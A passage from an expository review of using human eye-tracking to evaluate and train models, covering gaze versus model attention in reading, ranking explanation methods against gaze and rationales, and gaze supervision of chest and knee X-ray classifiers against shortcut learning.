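Replacing BERT with people would bring the test closer to human decisions. Researchers could take the relation task, keep the five words in each sentence that the original readers looked at longest, and replace the rest with blanks of the same length. New readers would say whether the sentence contained the relation. Fisher and Shebilske tried an early version of this idea, but they tested comprehension and removed only words that received no fixations.

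The result needs a comparison, so a second group should see five other words from the same sentence, matched as closely as possible in length and frequency. If 80 per cent of answers are correct with the most-fixated words and 78 per cent with the matched words, the most-fixated words are barely more useful than the others. If only 60 per cent are correct with the matched words, the most-fixated words are more useful for some reason other than being long and rare. Half the sentences should lack the relation, so that guessing "yes" every time no longer produces a high score.

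A third group could see the five words that people looked at longest during ordinary reading. If people did better with the words from the relation task, that would show that having a question directed readers' eyes to useful evidence. A fourth group could see the sentence without those five words. If this group did nearly as well as people who saw the whole sentence, the words would be sufficient for the answer but not necessary.

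Even this experiment would show what new readers can decide from these words alone, and the original readers may have relied on other words. Someone who sees only "awarded" and "Prize" has to rely on them, but the original reader might have relied on "won" in the next clause. To test decisions made from complete sentences, researchers would still have to change single words and leave the rest of each sentence intact.

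### Do models that match human gaze give better answers?

A possible defence of gaze agreement is that models tend to be more accurate when they attend to the same words as people. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*. They recorded the eye movements of 23 people reading 32 film plots of around 200 to 250 words. For the main comparison, people could see the plot while choosing one of five answers to a question about it.

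They measured the difference between human and model attention with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Divergence = Σ *H*(word) × log(*H*(word) ÷ *M*(word))

*H* is a word's share of human gaze and *M* is its share of the model's attention. The divergence is zero when the two match exactly. For each type of model, Sood and colleagues counted how many of the nine best versions answered the question about each plot correctly. They correlated this count with the divergence, so a negative correlation means the models did better on plots where their attention was more like human gaze.

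| Model type | Accuracy | Correlation between divergence and correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older, recurrent network) | 84% | −0.73 |
| Convolutional network | 83% | −0.72 |
| XLNet (a transformer) | 91% | −0.16 (not significant) |

XLNet was the most accurate, but its attention was significantly less like human gaze than the LSTM's. Sood and colleagues conclude that similarity to human attention does not guarantee the best performance, and they advise against forcing every type of model to imitate it.

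The strong correlations for the two older types may partly result from the study's design. Sood and colleagues chose 16 plots on which most of these models failed and 16 on which most succeeded. Different people read the two sets, so differences between the readers or the texts could have contributed to the correlations. XLNet got nearly all the questions right, so its score had little variation that could correlate with anything.

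How well a model's attention matches human gaze also depends on how researchers extract the attention. Sood and colleagues took the maximum attention weights from XLNet's last layer. Brandl and colleagues found almost no match with gaze when they averaged the attention in BERT's last layer, but a good match when they used attention flow. XLNet's attention might look more human if measured another way.

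Wu and colleagues found a similar lack of connection when they used gradient saliency. After fine-tuning, the standard version of BERT matched fixation times better than BERT large and RoBERTa, although those two were more accurate. Models also matched the more accurate readers no more closely than the less accurate ones. On film reviews, the standard BERT's correlation was 0.61 with the average of all the readers but averaged only 0.41 with individual readers, so averaging again made gaze look more predictable than it is.

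### Larger models fit reading times less well

More recent studies test whether larger language models resemble human readers more closely. Most compare reading times with surprisal, a measure of how hard a word is to predict. They therefore provide evidence about why people look longer at some words than others, and only indirectly about which words a decision depends on.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes work by Oh and Schuler in which language models' surprisal fitted reading times better as training text increased to about 2 billion words, and worse beyond that. Current models learn from far more text. As the paper's title indicates, the best fit comes from models that behave like n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words just before it.

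One explanation is that large models are too good at predicting rare words. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that these models tend to underestimate how long people spend on names and overestimate how long they spend on function words. Suppose a small model gives "Fitzgerald's" a surprisal of 14 bits, while a large model that has learned about the director gives it 4. At the illustrative 3 milliseconds per bit used earlier, the large model would predict a gaze 30 milliseconds shorter, even though a reader who has never heard of the director still needs that time.

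*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects another possible explanation, that large models had already seen the test texts during training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) finds the same pattern in brain scans as in eye movements.

Surprisal reduces a model's processing of each word to one number, so a larger model might still resemble readers more closely in its internal representations. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* by predicting reading times from the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. Larger models have longer lists, which can improve a regression's fit even if the numbers are meaningless. The researchers therefore compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same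 size, up to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The trained models' advantage shrank with size and disappeared at a few billion parameters on most of the data sets.

The title of *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) suggests that the debate continues. But if large models do fit reading times worse because they have learned more names and rare words than people have, a poor match with gaze may reflect that extra knowledge rather than a mistake in how they process the sentence.

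## Ranking explanation methods by their agreement with gaze

Researchers use gaze to rank methods of explaining a model, preferring the method whose scores best match where people looked. In 2024, Brandl and colleagues asked whether cheap webcam recordings could replace rationales as the human reference for these rankings.

### Four models and five explanation methods

The recordings came from WebQAmGaze, Ribeiro and colleagues' collection. Brandl and colleagues analysed a part of it in which 126 people read in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. The readers saw a question, then looked for the answer in a Wikipedia passage. The English passages averaged 97 words. Other people had already marked the answer in each passage, usually one to three words, and these answers served as the rationales.

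Brandl and colleagues trained four multilingual transformers (mBERT, a smaller version of it, and two sizes of XLMR) to pick out the answer. They then scored the words of each passage in five ways.

| Method | How it scores a word |
|---|---|
| First-layer attention | Averages the attention weights in the first layer |
| Last-layer attention | Averages the attention weights in the last layer |
| Attention rollout | Combines the attention weights of successive layers |
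| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the numbers representing the word by the rate at which the output changes with them |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the words |

LRP is based on conservation, the principle that the words' scores should add up to the output they explain. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that existing techniques can badly violate this principle in transformers. It proposed treating some parts of the network's calculation as constants when computing the scores, which doesn't change the model's predictions. Brandl and colleagues used this corrected LRP and describe it as more faithful than other explanations of transformers, although one of the colleagues, Oliver Eberle, had helped develop it.

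### Recovering the marked answer

They first checked how well the answer could be recovered from each set of scores, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a randomly chosen answer word and a randomly chosen other word from the same passage:

AUC = *p*(answer word scores higher) + ½ × *p*(the scores are equal)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average scores for gaze ranged from about 0.59 to 0.73. LRP scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.96, depending on the model and language, while attention-based methods mostly stayed below 0.65. Gaze therefore contains some information about where the answer is, but usually less than the best explanations.

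Part of that information may come from where people stopped reading. Participants pressed a key once they found the answer, so many may never have read the rest of the passage. Suppose a reader spends 200 milliseconds on every word until she reaches an answer a quarter of the way through, then stops. The answer's reading time equals that of the quarter she read and exceeds that of the three-quarters she didn't, so the AUC is 0.75 + 0.25/2, or 0.875. If the answer comes at the very end, the AUC is 0.5, though she gave the answer no extra time in either case. Brandl and colleagues suspected such an effect and found that gaze was worse at recovering answers that came later in the text.

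Ribeiro and colleagues detected no difference between correct and incorrect responses in the share of looking time that people gave to the answer (*p* = 0.93), so this share is also a poor indicator of whether they found it.

### The case for gaze as a substitute

For the main comparison, Brandl and colleagues ranked the five methods twice, once by agreement with the rationales and once by agreement with gaze. To measure agreement, they ordered the words by a method's scores and compared how quickly those scores and the human evidence built up along that order. Four models and three languages gave 12 pairs of rankings, nine of which correlated significantly, at between 0.52 and 0.97.

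This is a reasonable argument for using gaze when rationales are unavailable. A researcher who trusts rationales will often get a similar ranking of explanation methods from webcam recordings, without asking anyone to mark text. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace high-quality rationales but is useful when collecting them isn't feasible.

With five methods and no ties, rank correlations can only be multiples of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 between five pairs of ranks would be far from significant. The published correlations must therefore rest on more data points, possibly the three training runs of each model. Those runs share the same passages and readers, so they are not independent tests of whether gaze and rationales agree.

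Even a perfect correlation would show only that the two human references agree. Researchers would need a third ranking, from a test that changes the text and measures the effect on the model, to learn whether either reference identifies the more faithful method. Brandl and colleagues report no such test for these models. In their 2022 study, closer agreement with gaze did not come with greater faithfulness.

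### Why first-layer attention does better against gaze

First-layer attention tended to rank higher when methods were ranked by agreement with gaze than by agreement with rationales, which fits earlier findings that attention in early layers correlates well with reading times. For the larger XLMR, however, first-layer attention tended to rank first in both cases. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), a study of how people read chatbot responses, notes that comparisons of gaze and attention have used different layers and measures and often produced varied findings.

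A transformer's first layer has not yet combined words into phrases, so its attention weights depend on individual word pieces, their positions, and comparisons between pairs of them. These weights can reflect a match between a word in the question and one in the passage, but they are far from the model's output, whereas LRP scores are calculated backward from it.

Agreement with the rationale also depends on far fewer words than agreement with gaze. In English, the marked answer takes up less than 3 per cent of an average passage, so a method's agreement with the rationale depends almost entirely on how it scores those two or three words. Its agreement with gaze depends on every word that people looked at, and across all the tasks in WebQAmGaze, only about 5 per cent of fixations landed on the marked answer. To agree with gaze, a method therefore mostly has to predict how people divided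 their time among the other words, which depends strongly on word length and rarity.

Sensitivity to surface properties of words may therefore increase an explanation's agreement with gaze, but the rankings alone don't establish this. A simple control would be to add a sixth "explanation" that scores each word by its number of letters. If word length ranked above LRP on agreement with gaze but not on agreement with rationales, sensitivity to surface properties would be enough to explain the advantage of first-layer attention.

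### A five-word example

Suppose a model reads "Ann beat Montgomery in Philadelphia" and is asked "Did Ann win?" It gives "yes" a probability of 0.90. Explanation A scores words mostly by their length, and explanation B scores them mostly by how much the answer depends on them. All the numbers are invented.

| Word | Share of looking time | Explanation A | Explanation B | Probability of "yes" without the word |
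|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| beat | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Montgomery | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| in | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Philadelphia | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

A simple measure of agreement adds up the smaller of the two shares for each word, so identical distributions score 1. Suppose a person marks "Ann beat" as the rationale, which gives each of those words a share of 0.5. For comprehensiveness, suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.82 without A's top two words and 0.15 without B's.

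| Test | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with gaze | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Agreement with the rationale | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Explanation A matches gaze much better than B but does worse on every other measure. Someone who knew the question would probably spend more time on "Ann" and "beat" than these figures show. But B would match gaze better than A only if the two words' combined share rose from 34 per cent to more than 57.5 per cent. In WebQAmGaze, people looking for an answer spent only slightly longer on the words in the answer than on other words.

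The example also shows that gaze can be a poor measure of plausibility. Few people would accept "Montgomery" and "Philadelphia" as the reasons to think Ann won, even if they had looked at those names longest. Rationales at least record which words people would point to as their reasons.

### Webcam errors and short answers

Webcam eye tracking can't reliably identify which word a person is looking at. Ribeiro and colleagues found average errors of roughly 75 to 140 pixels, depending on the screen. The box around the word "in" was 48 pixels wide and the box around "competitive" was 150, and both were 40 pixels high. An error of 100 pixels can therefore move a fixation to another word or another line. In one sentence, a large share of the looking time was recorded on the word "such" but probably belonged to the word before it, "vehicle".

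These errors may also exaggerate the effect of word length. A stray fixation is about three times as likely to land in the box for "competitive" as in the box for "in", because the box for "competitive" is wider. Any explanation that favours long words would then agree better with the recording, for a reason unrelated to reading. The webcam data correlated with laboratory recordings of the same texts at 0.35 to 0.76, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because people in the laboratory also look longer at long words.

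Better recordings might make gaze a better reference. For two sets of English passages, Brandl and colleagues also had recordings from unpaid volunteers, whose webcams tracked their eyes more accurately. The answer was easier to recover from the volunteers' gaze, with median AUCs of 0.77 to 0.81. Glasses seem to be one source of error. Among ten people using the same laptop, the tracker placed 54 per cent of gaze samples near the right point for people without glasses, compared with 20 per cent for people wearing them.

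The marked answers have a different weakness as a reference, because they can leave out words that a model needs to find the answer. Suppose the question is "When did the bridge open?" and the passage says that work began in 1926 and the bridge opened in 1932. The marked answer is "1932", but a model needs "opened" to choose between the two dates. A faithful explanation might give "opened" a high score, which would lower its agreement with the marked answer. Ribeiro and colleagues also report that some of the marked answers were ambiguous or only partly correct, and they accepted other responses when they judged what participants had typed.

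### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument and a reply

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using answers supplied by people applies to both rationales and gaze, however accurate the recordings. If the model in the bridge example wrongly answers "1926", a faithful explanation may well highlight "1926", even though annotators would not mark it as the rationale and a successful reader would not focus on it. Brandl and colleagues dropped the passages on which a model's answer overlapped too little with the marked answer, which removed many of the cases where faithfulness and human agreement are most likely to conflict.

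A gaze recording also doesn't change with the model being explained. If one model relies on a name and another on a date, faithful explanations of the two will differ, but explanations of both models score higher for highlighting the same words, the ones people looked at.

Ranking explanations by how well people perform when they see them, instead of by agreement with gaze, would not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 questions. A user who always trusts it gets 80 right. A user who rejects the answers with highlighted punctuation, and gets half of those questions right herself, scores 90. The explanations have helped her, but they do not show which words the model used.

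The usual reply is that explanations are for people, so it matters whether people can make sense of them. A heat-map that people can't relate to anything in the image may be of little use, even if it is faithful. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations of medical AI, measures plausibility alongside consistency and finds that a method can be consistent without being very plausible. It suggests that eye tracking could improve the human reference by showing whether radiologists look at the tissue around a lesion as well as the lesion.

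Jacovi and Goldberg can accept most of this, because they treat usefulness as a legitimate question that is separate from faithfulness. The reply justifies collecting human data, but it doesn't make agreement with gaze a measure of faithfulness, or a direct measure of usefulness. Researchers can test usefulness directly by giving people an explanation and counting how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Keeping the two questions separate matters because persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out.

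### Changing the reference changes the winner

Recent evaluations of image models show how much a ranking can depend on the test. *There is More to Attention* compared seven methods on photographs of Mexican buildings, using gaze recordings from people identifying the architectural style. It also ran deletion tests, which remove the most relevant regions first, and insertion tests, which add them first. The table shows three of the methods: AttnLRP (a version of LRP for transformers), attention rollout, and RFEM-Class (which the paper introduces).

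| Method | Similarity to gaze (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM-Class | 0.667 | 0.282 | 0.878 |
| Attention rollout | 0.647 | 0.345 | 0.848 |
| AttnLRP | 0.551 | 0.315 | 0.552 |

AttnLRP had the lowest similarity to gaze of the seven methods. It beat attention rollout on deletion and came second overall on a test that compares deleting the most relevant regions first with deleting the least relevant first. But it did worst on insertion, so the two kinds of faithfulness test gave conflicting results for it too. RFEM-Class did best on all three measures in the table, which shows that a method can both agree with gaze and be faithful.

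A ranking by gaze can also reverse when the images change. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* applied three related methods to the same type of network. By one measure of similarity to gaze, GradCAM scored highest on photographs of birds (0.61), followed by AblationCAM (0.60) and ScoreCAM (0.57). On chest X-rays, ScoreCAM scored highest (0.74), followed by AblationCAM (0.64) and GradCAM (0.55).

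The choice of similarity measure also affects the ranking. On the X-rays, the least accurate classifier (64 per cent) had the highest score on one measure (0.82), but the correlation between its maps and gaze was about zero. The paper's explanation is that the maps highlight the right region with the wrong intensities. But a nearly uniform map could produce the same two results when people's fixations are widely spread, because it would overlap with them everywhere without matching where they are densest. According to the paper, resembling human behaviour does not make a method better.

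Results for text also vary. In the webcam study, gradient-based methods agreed best with human rationales. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), attention agreed best with them on one collection of posts, but gradient-based methods were more consistently faithful across languages.

Researchers who use faithfulness tests instead of gaze still have to choose between tests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two accepted criteria rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Its criteria include comprehensiveness and infidelity, which measures how poorly the scores predict changes in the output. Suppose deleting one word lowers the probability by 0.30 and deleting another lowers it by 0.28. An explanation that scores these words 0.90 and 0 picks the better single word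 to delete. Another that scores them 0.27 and 0.29 picks the slightly worse word but predicts both effects far more accurately.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes both of the usual approaches. Gradients measure the model's response to tiny changes, which may not predict its response when a whole word is removed. Deletion tests face the familiar objection that text with missing words is unlike the text the model learned from. The paper proposes training the model on text with gaps, so that its training data includes the kind of input used in the test.

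## Training X-ray models to attend where radiologists look

Gaze supervision rewards a model during training for matching human gaze, whereas ranking explanations by gaze leaves the model unchanged. Much of this work is in medical imaging, where researchers hope it will stop models from learning shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training images but have nothing to do with the disease.

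### The case for gaze supervision

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, describe a well-known example of shortcut learning. A network detected pneumonia very accurately in chest X-rays from one group of hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise a metal token in the corner of one hospital's scans, which helps to predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at that hospital. A chest drain can also be a shortcut, because doctors often use one to treat a collapsed lung and it shows up on the X-ray.

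Diagnostic labels alone can't correct this. A label indicates that a patient has pneumonia but not which part of the image shows it, so a network that relies on the token can score as well as one that relies on the lungs. Adding more X-rays from the same hospitals won't change that. A radiologist knows the token is irrelevant and rarely looks at it, so a record of her gaze contains information that the label lacks.

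For this purpose, fixations only need to fall mostly on the anatomy and rarely on the token. They don't need to mark the decisive evidence, so gaze could be useful even though radiologists fixate lesions they then miss and healthy spots that look suspicious.

Gaze data is also fairly quick to collect. In *Follow My Eye*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) recorded two radiologists grading knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. Recording their gaze took 31 to 60 per cent less time than having them draw boxes around the damage, depending on its severity. The finished model doesn't need an eye tracker, because it uses gaze only in training.

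### A penalty for looking elsewhere

Gaze supervision adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

Loss = task error + λ × distance between the model's map and the fixation map

The model's map shows how much each region contributes to its output, and λ sets how much a mismatch with the fixation map counts. Suppose we divide a chest X-ray into the left lung, the right lung, the heart and a corner with a token. The numbers below are invented, and the distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two maps.

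| | Left lung | Right lung | Heart | Token | Distance | Task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation map | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | | |
| Model that uses the token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Model that uses the lungs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

When the loss doesn't include gaze, training favours the model that uses the token, because its task error is lower. With λ at 0.5, training favours the model that uses the lungs, because its loss is 0.31 and the other model's is 0.65.

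Wang and colleagues built their maps from the last layer of a convolutional network, which measures the strength of many features at each location:

Map at a location = Σ (weight of a feature for the predicted grade) × (strength of the feature there)

The network's score for that grade is the average of this map over all locations, so the map shows how much each location contributes to the score. But each location in the last layer draws on a wide area of the original image, so a network could in principle carry information about a token to a location over the lung. The map would then highlight the lung even though the score depended on the token.

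Because radiologists differ in how they scan an image, Wang and colleagues let the network adjust the penalty as it learned:

Penalty = *D* ÷ (2σ²) + log σ

*D* is the average squared difference between the two maps, and the network learns σ. A larger σ gives disagreement less weight but increases the second term. For a given *D*, the penalty is smallest when σ² equals *D*, so a mismatch adds less to the penalty when the maps are far apart.

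They added fixation maps for 100 X-rays to training sets of 200 to 1,000. Accuracy on 1,000 test images rose for all three networks at all five training set sizes. For the smallest network, it rose from 44.7 to 49.9 per cent with 200 training images and from 60.4 to 62.8 per cent with 1,000. Adding more fixation maps did not reliably help. With 1,000 training images, a medium-sized network scored 61.6 per cent without fixation maps, 64.9 with 100 and 61.7 with 200.

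### Hiding what the radiologist did not look at

Ma and colleagues used gaze to choose which parts of the image to hide, instead of penalising the model's map. Their model, a vision transformer, divides each image into 196 patches. They kept the 49 patches that the radiologist had looked at most and masked the rest.

They tested this on two collections of images. For the first, they tracked the gaze of a radiologist with ten years' experience reading 410 mammograms. The second had 1,170 chest X-rays, 268 of which showed a collapsed lung, with gaze data from three radiologists. They used a random fifth of each collection for testing.

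| Model | Mammograms: accuracy | Mammograms: AUC | Chest X-rays: accuracy | Chest X-rays: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 83.1% | 0.854 | 81.2% | 0.745 |
| The same with the gaze mask | 92.8% | 0.942 | 85.6% | 0.741 |
| Larger vision transformer | 88.0% | 0.909 | 86.0% | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional network) | 91.6% | 0.946 | 69.2% | 0.693 |

The mammogram test set had only about 83 images, so the apparently large gain amounts to eight more correct answers. An ordinary ResNet-50 got only one fewer image right than the gaze-guided model. On the chest X-rays, always answering "no collapsed lung" would have been right about 77 per cent of the time. The gaze mask raised accuracy there but not AUC.

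Another result fits poorly with the idea that the longest looks mark the decisive evidence. When Ma and colleagues kept only a single block of 49 patches around the most-viewed point, accuracy on mammograms fell to 79.5 per cent, below the 83.1 per cent achieved without gaze data. They suggest that a radiologist's gaze may be too spread out for one block to capture.

To check for shortcuts, the team compared Grad-CAM maps, which estimate the regions a network relies on, with and without gaze guidance. They judged by eye that guidance improved the map in 264 of the 410 mammograms, often by moving the highlighted area from the background to the breast. The 410 mammograms are the whole collection, so the network had presumably been trained on most of them. Some of the shortcuts may have come from how the team prepared the images. They cropped diseased mammograms around the mass and healthy ones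 at random, so healthy crops may have contained more background.

A model with a better attention map may still use the background. Ma and colleagues worried that masking would discard useful context, so they added the hidden patches back before the last layer. The final prediction could then depend on any part of the image, including a token visible in the X-ray.

### Comparing gaze with random masks

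A follow-up, *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), included the control missing from the first study. The team applied masks in about half of the training batches and needed none for testing. They also estimated how often the model used shortcuts by counting test images whose Grad-CAM maps highlighted irrelevant regions. The results for mammograms follow.

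| Patches kept in training | Accuracy | AUC | Maps on irrelevant regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.4% | 0.888 | 50% |
| Random | 90.4% | 0.902 | 54% |
| Conspicuous objects found by a program | 91.6% | 0.940 | 48% |
| Most viewed by the radiologist | 94.0% | 0.940 | 38% |

Masks based on gaze did better than random masks on all three measures, so the benefit doesn't come only from hiding parts of the image. But the difference in accuracy amounts to about three mammograms. A program that outlines conspicuous objects matched gaze on AUC, which suggests that part of the benefit doesn't require radiologists' gaze data.

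The small vision transformer without gaze also did much better than in the first paper, where it scored 83.1 per cent on the same collection. Most of the gain from gaze reported in the first paper disappears when measured against this newer baseline. On such a small test set, changes in training can evidently affect the score as much as gaze does.

### Predicting gaze as a side task

Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2021), in *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*, trained a network to diagnose an image and, as a side task, to predict facts about how someone had looked at it:

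Loss = diagnosis error + Σ α × error in predicting a gaze statistic

Each statistic has its own weight, α. Both tasks share most of the network, so the diagnosis can also use features that help predict gaze. Nothing requires the network's map to match the fixations.

They compared this with two methods that do push the map towards the gaze. One, from an earlier paper by the same group, *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision*, penalises the model when the regions that most influence it differ from those people looked at longest. The table shows average AUCs over ten training runs.

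| Images | No gaze | Heat-map penalty | Activation-map penalty | Side task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.783 | 0.830 |
| Chest X-rays, any abnormality | 0.838 | 0.831 | 0.829 | 0.843 |
| Brain scans, spreading cancer | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.653 | 0.808 |

Both penalties did worse than training without gaze, though some of the differences were small. Saab and colleagues were promoting the side task and may have tuned the alternatives less carefully. Even so, the result shows that rewarding gaze agreement can reduce accuracy.

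The most useful statistic for two of the three tasks was "diffusivity", the longest time the person spent looking at any one part of the image. It indicates how concentrated the person's gaze was but not where, so a network that learns to predict it gets no direct information about which region contains the evidence.

Gaze statistics can even substitute for diagnostic labels when training a model. People scan normal and abnormal images differently, so Saab and colleagues used four gaze statistics, none of which records a location, to guess whether each training image was abnormal. A network trained on these guesses reached an AUC of 0.766 for collapsed lungs, compared with 0.815 for one trained on real labels. Gaze can therefore improve a model by giving some indication of what the radiologist concluded, even if it doesn't show why.

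### Larger training sets and separate findings

Gaze may help less when labelled images are plentiful. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, combined gaze data for 1,724 chest X-rays with nearly 190,000 X-rays that had only labels. Adding gaze made no significant difference to how well the model classified X-rays, but the model's maps overlapped more with the abnormalities that radiologists had outlined by hand. Adding the penalty from Wang and colleagues brought no further improvement.

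Radiologists reading a chest X-ray check for many conditions, so a map of all their fixations covers much of the image. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used the timing of dictated reports to isolate the fixations around each mention of a finding, and trained a model on those. A model trained on all the fixations instead located abnormalities about as poorly as one trained without gaze data. Even with fixations selected by timing, seven X-rays with gaze data were only about as useful for training as one with hand-drawn outlines.

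Newer models use more detailed links between gaze and findings. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) proposes GazeX, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters that processes X-rays and text. Its training data pair each finding with the associated clusters of fixations, and the model learns to predict where those clusters are. It also learns from videos of how radiologists' attention moves over the image. Predicting the clusters well would show that GazeX has learned where radiologists look for a finding, but not that its reports depend on those parts of the image.

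Some newer systems also combine gaze with other information, which makes it harder to isolate what gaze contributes. CoGaze, from *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026), uses gaze, the patient's clinical context and the angle of the X-ray. The paper reports improvements in writing reports, classifying diseases, outlining regions and matching images to text. Clinical context could explain some of these, because the reason for ordering an X-ray often hints at the diagnosis. *Eyes on the Image* (Riju, Joy and Anwar, 2025) describes a classifier that combines fixations with boxes and transcribed speech. A radiologist's words may name the disease outright, so a fair test of gaze has to remove it and keep everything else.

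### The same idea in text classification

Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence Classification with Human Attention*, used estimates of human attention from eye-tracking collections to guide the attention of recurrent networks. They report substantial improvements in judging sentiment, finding grammatical errors and detecting abusive language. The same reading habits helped with three tasks that depend on different words, which suggests that gaze provides a general hint about which words carry content. Hollenstein, Bigiolli and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing NLP with Cognitive Language Processing Signals*, instead added reading times to a network's input. The network's score for identifying relations, which combines precision and completeness on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 57.7 to 62.0. Recordings of readers' brain activity raised it to 65.1, so the benefit isn't specific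 to how long people look, although the team used fixations to match the brain activity to words.

### Why better accuracy is not enough

The table compares how the five imaging studies with detailed results tested their models.

| Study | Tested on a hospital absent from training | Random or shuffled gaze | How they assessed the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Examples shown beside boxes |
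| Ma and colleagues, first study | No | No | By eye |
| Ma and colleagues, follow-up | No | Random masks | By eye |
| Saab and colleagues | No | No | Overlap with known abnormalities |
| Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues | No | No | Overlap with hand-drawn outlines |

The lack of testing on images from other hospitals is a serious gap, because the case for gaze supervision is based on a model that failed on images from hospitals outside its training data. If the test images contain the same tokens as the training images, a model that stops using them as a shortcut may even lose accuracy. Overlap between the map and a known abnormality is better evidence than a general impression of the map, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. None of these studies altered the image to see whether the diagnosis changed.

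Gaze could raise accuracy without marking the evidence that decided the radiologist's diagnosis. For example, it may help the network find the relevant area. Signs of osteoarthritis in a knee X-ray are in and around the joint, so fixations can direct the network there without showing which detail determined the grade. Boxes also indicate location, and Wang and colleagues found that they improved accuracy about as much as gaze did.

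Training with gaze data may also act as regularisation, a constraint that makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images. Wang and colleagues found that gaze narrowed the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, which they interpreted as less memorisation. Many constraints could have that effect, including some unrelated to where people look.

Shuffling the gaze data would help separate these explanations. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent without gaze and 86 per cent with it. The researchers then retrain it, pairing each X-ray with the fixation map from another patient with the same diagnosis. If it still scores 86 per cent, the gain comes from regularisation or from learning roughly where the lungs are. If it scores 81 per cent, most of the gain depends on where the radiologist looked in that image. Even then, the fixations may only show the model where the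 lesion is, as a box drawn around it would.

To test whether gaze supervision has removed a shortcut, researchers need to change the shortcut and see how the model responds. They could paste the hospital's token into X-rays from other hospitals and measure how much the predicted probability of pneumonia rises. If it rises from 0.30 to 0.60 before gaze supervision and only from 0.30 to 0.32 afterwards, the model has largely stopped relying on the token. If it still rises to 0.60 while the map now highlights the lungs, the diagnosis still depends on the token even though the map has changed.

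## Valid signals that people do not look at, and what a reward for gaze agreement does to them

A model that learns to avoid whatever specialists ignore may lose features that carry medical information, because specialists overlook some of those too. A hospital's metal token is a persuasive example in favor of gaze supervision because it has nothing to do with pneumonia, but knee X-rays and photographs of the retina contain medically informative features that specialists overlook.

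### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. This could be because something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or because their knees have damage that the grade does not reflect.

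In 2021, Emma Pierson, David Cutler and colleagues tested these explanations by training a convolutional network to predict a patient's pain from an X-ray. Most earlier networks were trained to predict the radiologist's grade, so they could hardly detect anything the grade leaves out. The data came from 4,172 people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295. Patients scored their pain from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain, and Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average.

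To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity explains, the researchers fitted a regression:

Pain score = *a* + *b* × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + *c* × severity

Here *b* is the gap that remains between patients whose knees are equally severe by that measure.

| Severity measure | Remaining gap | Share of gap explained | Variance in pain explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | | |
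| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 10% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% | 16% |

The network also explained more of the pain gap than the grade did, both between income groups (32 per cent against 16) and between education groups (30 per cent against 8). It predicts any one patient's pain poorly, leaving 84 per cent of the variance unexplained. But its results show that ordinary X-rays contain information about pain that the grade omits.

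Radiologists' other measurements don't fully account for this information. The grade and 18 further features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, explained 73 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions. Holding all 19 constant did not weaken the link between the predictions and pain. Pierson and colleagues could not identify what else the network was using.

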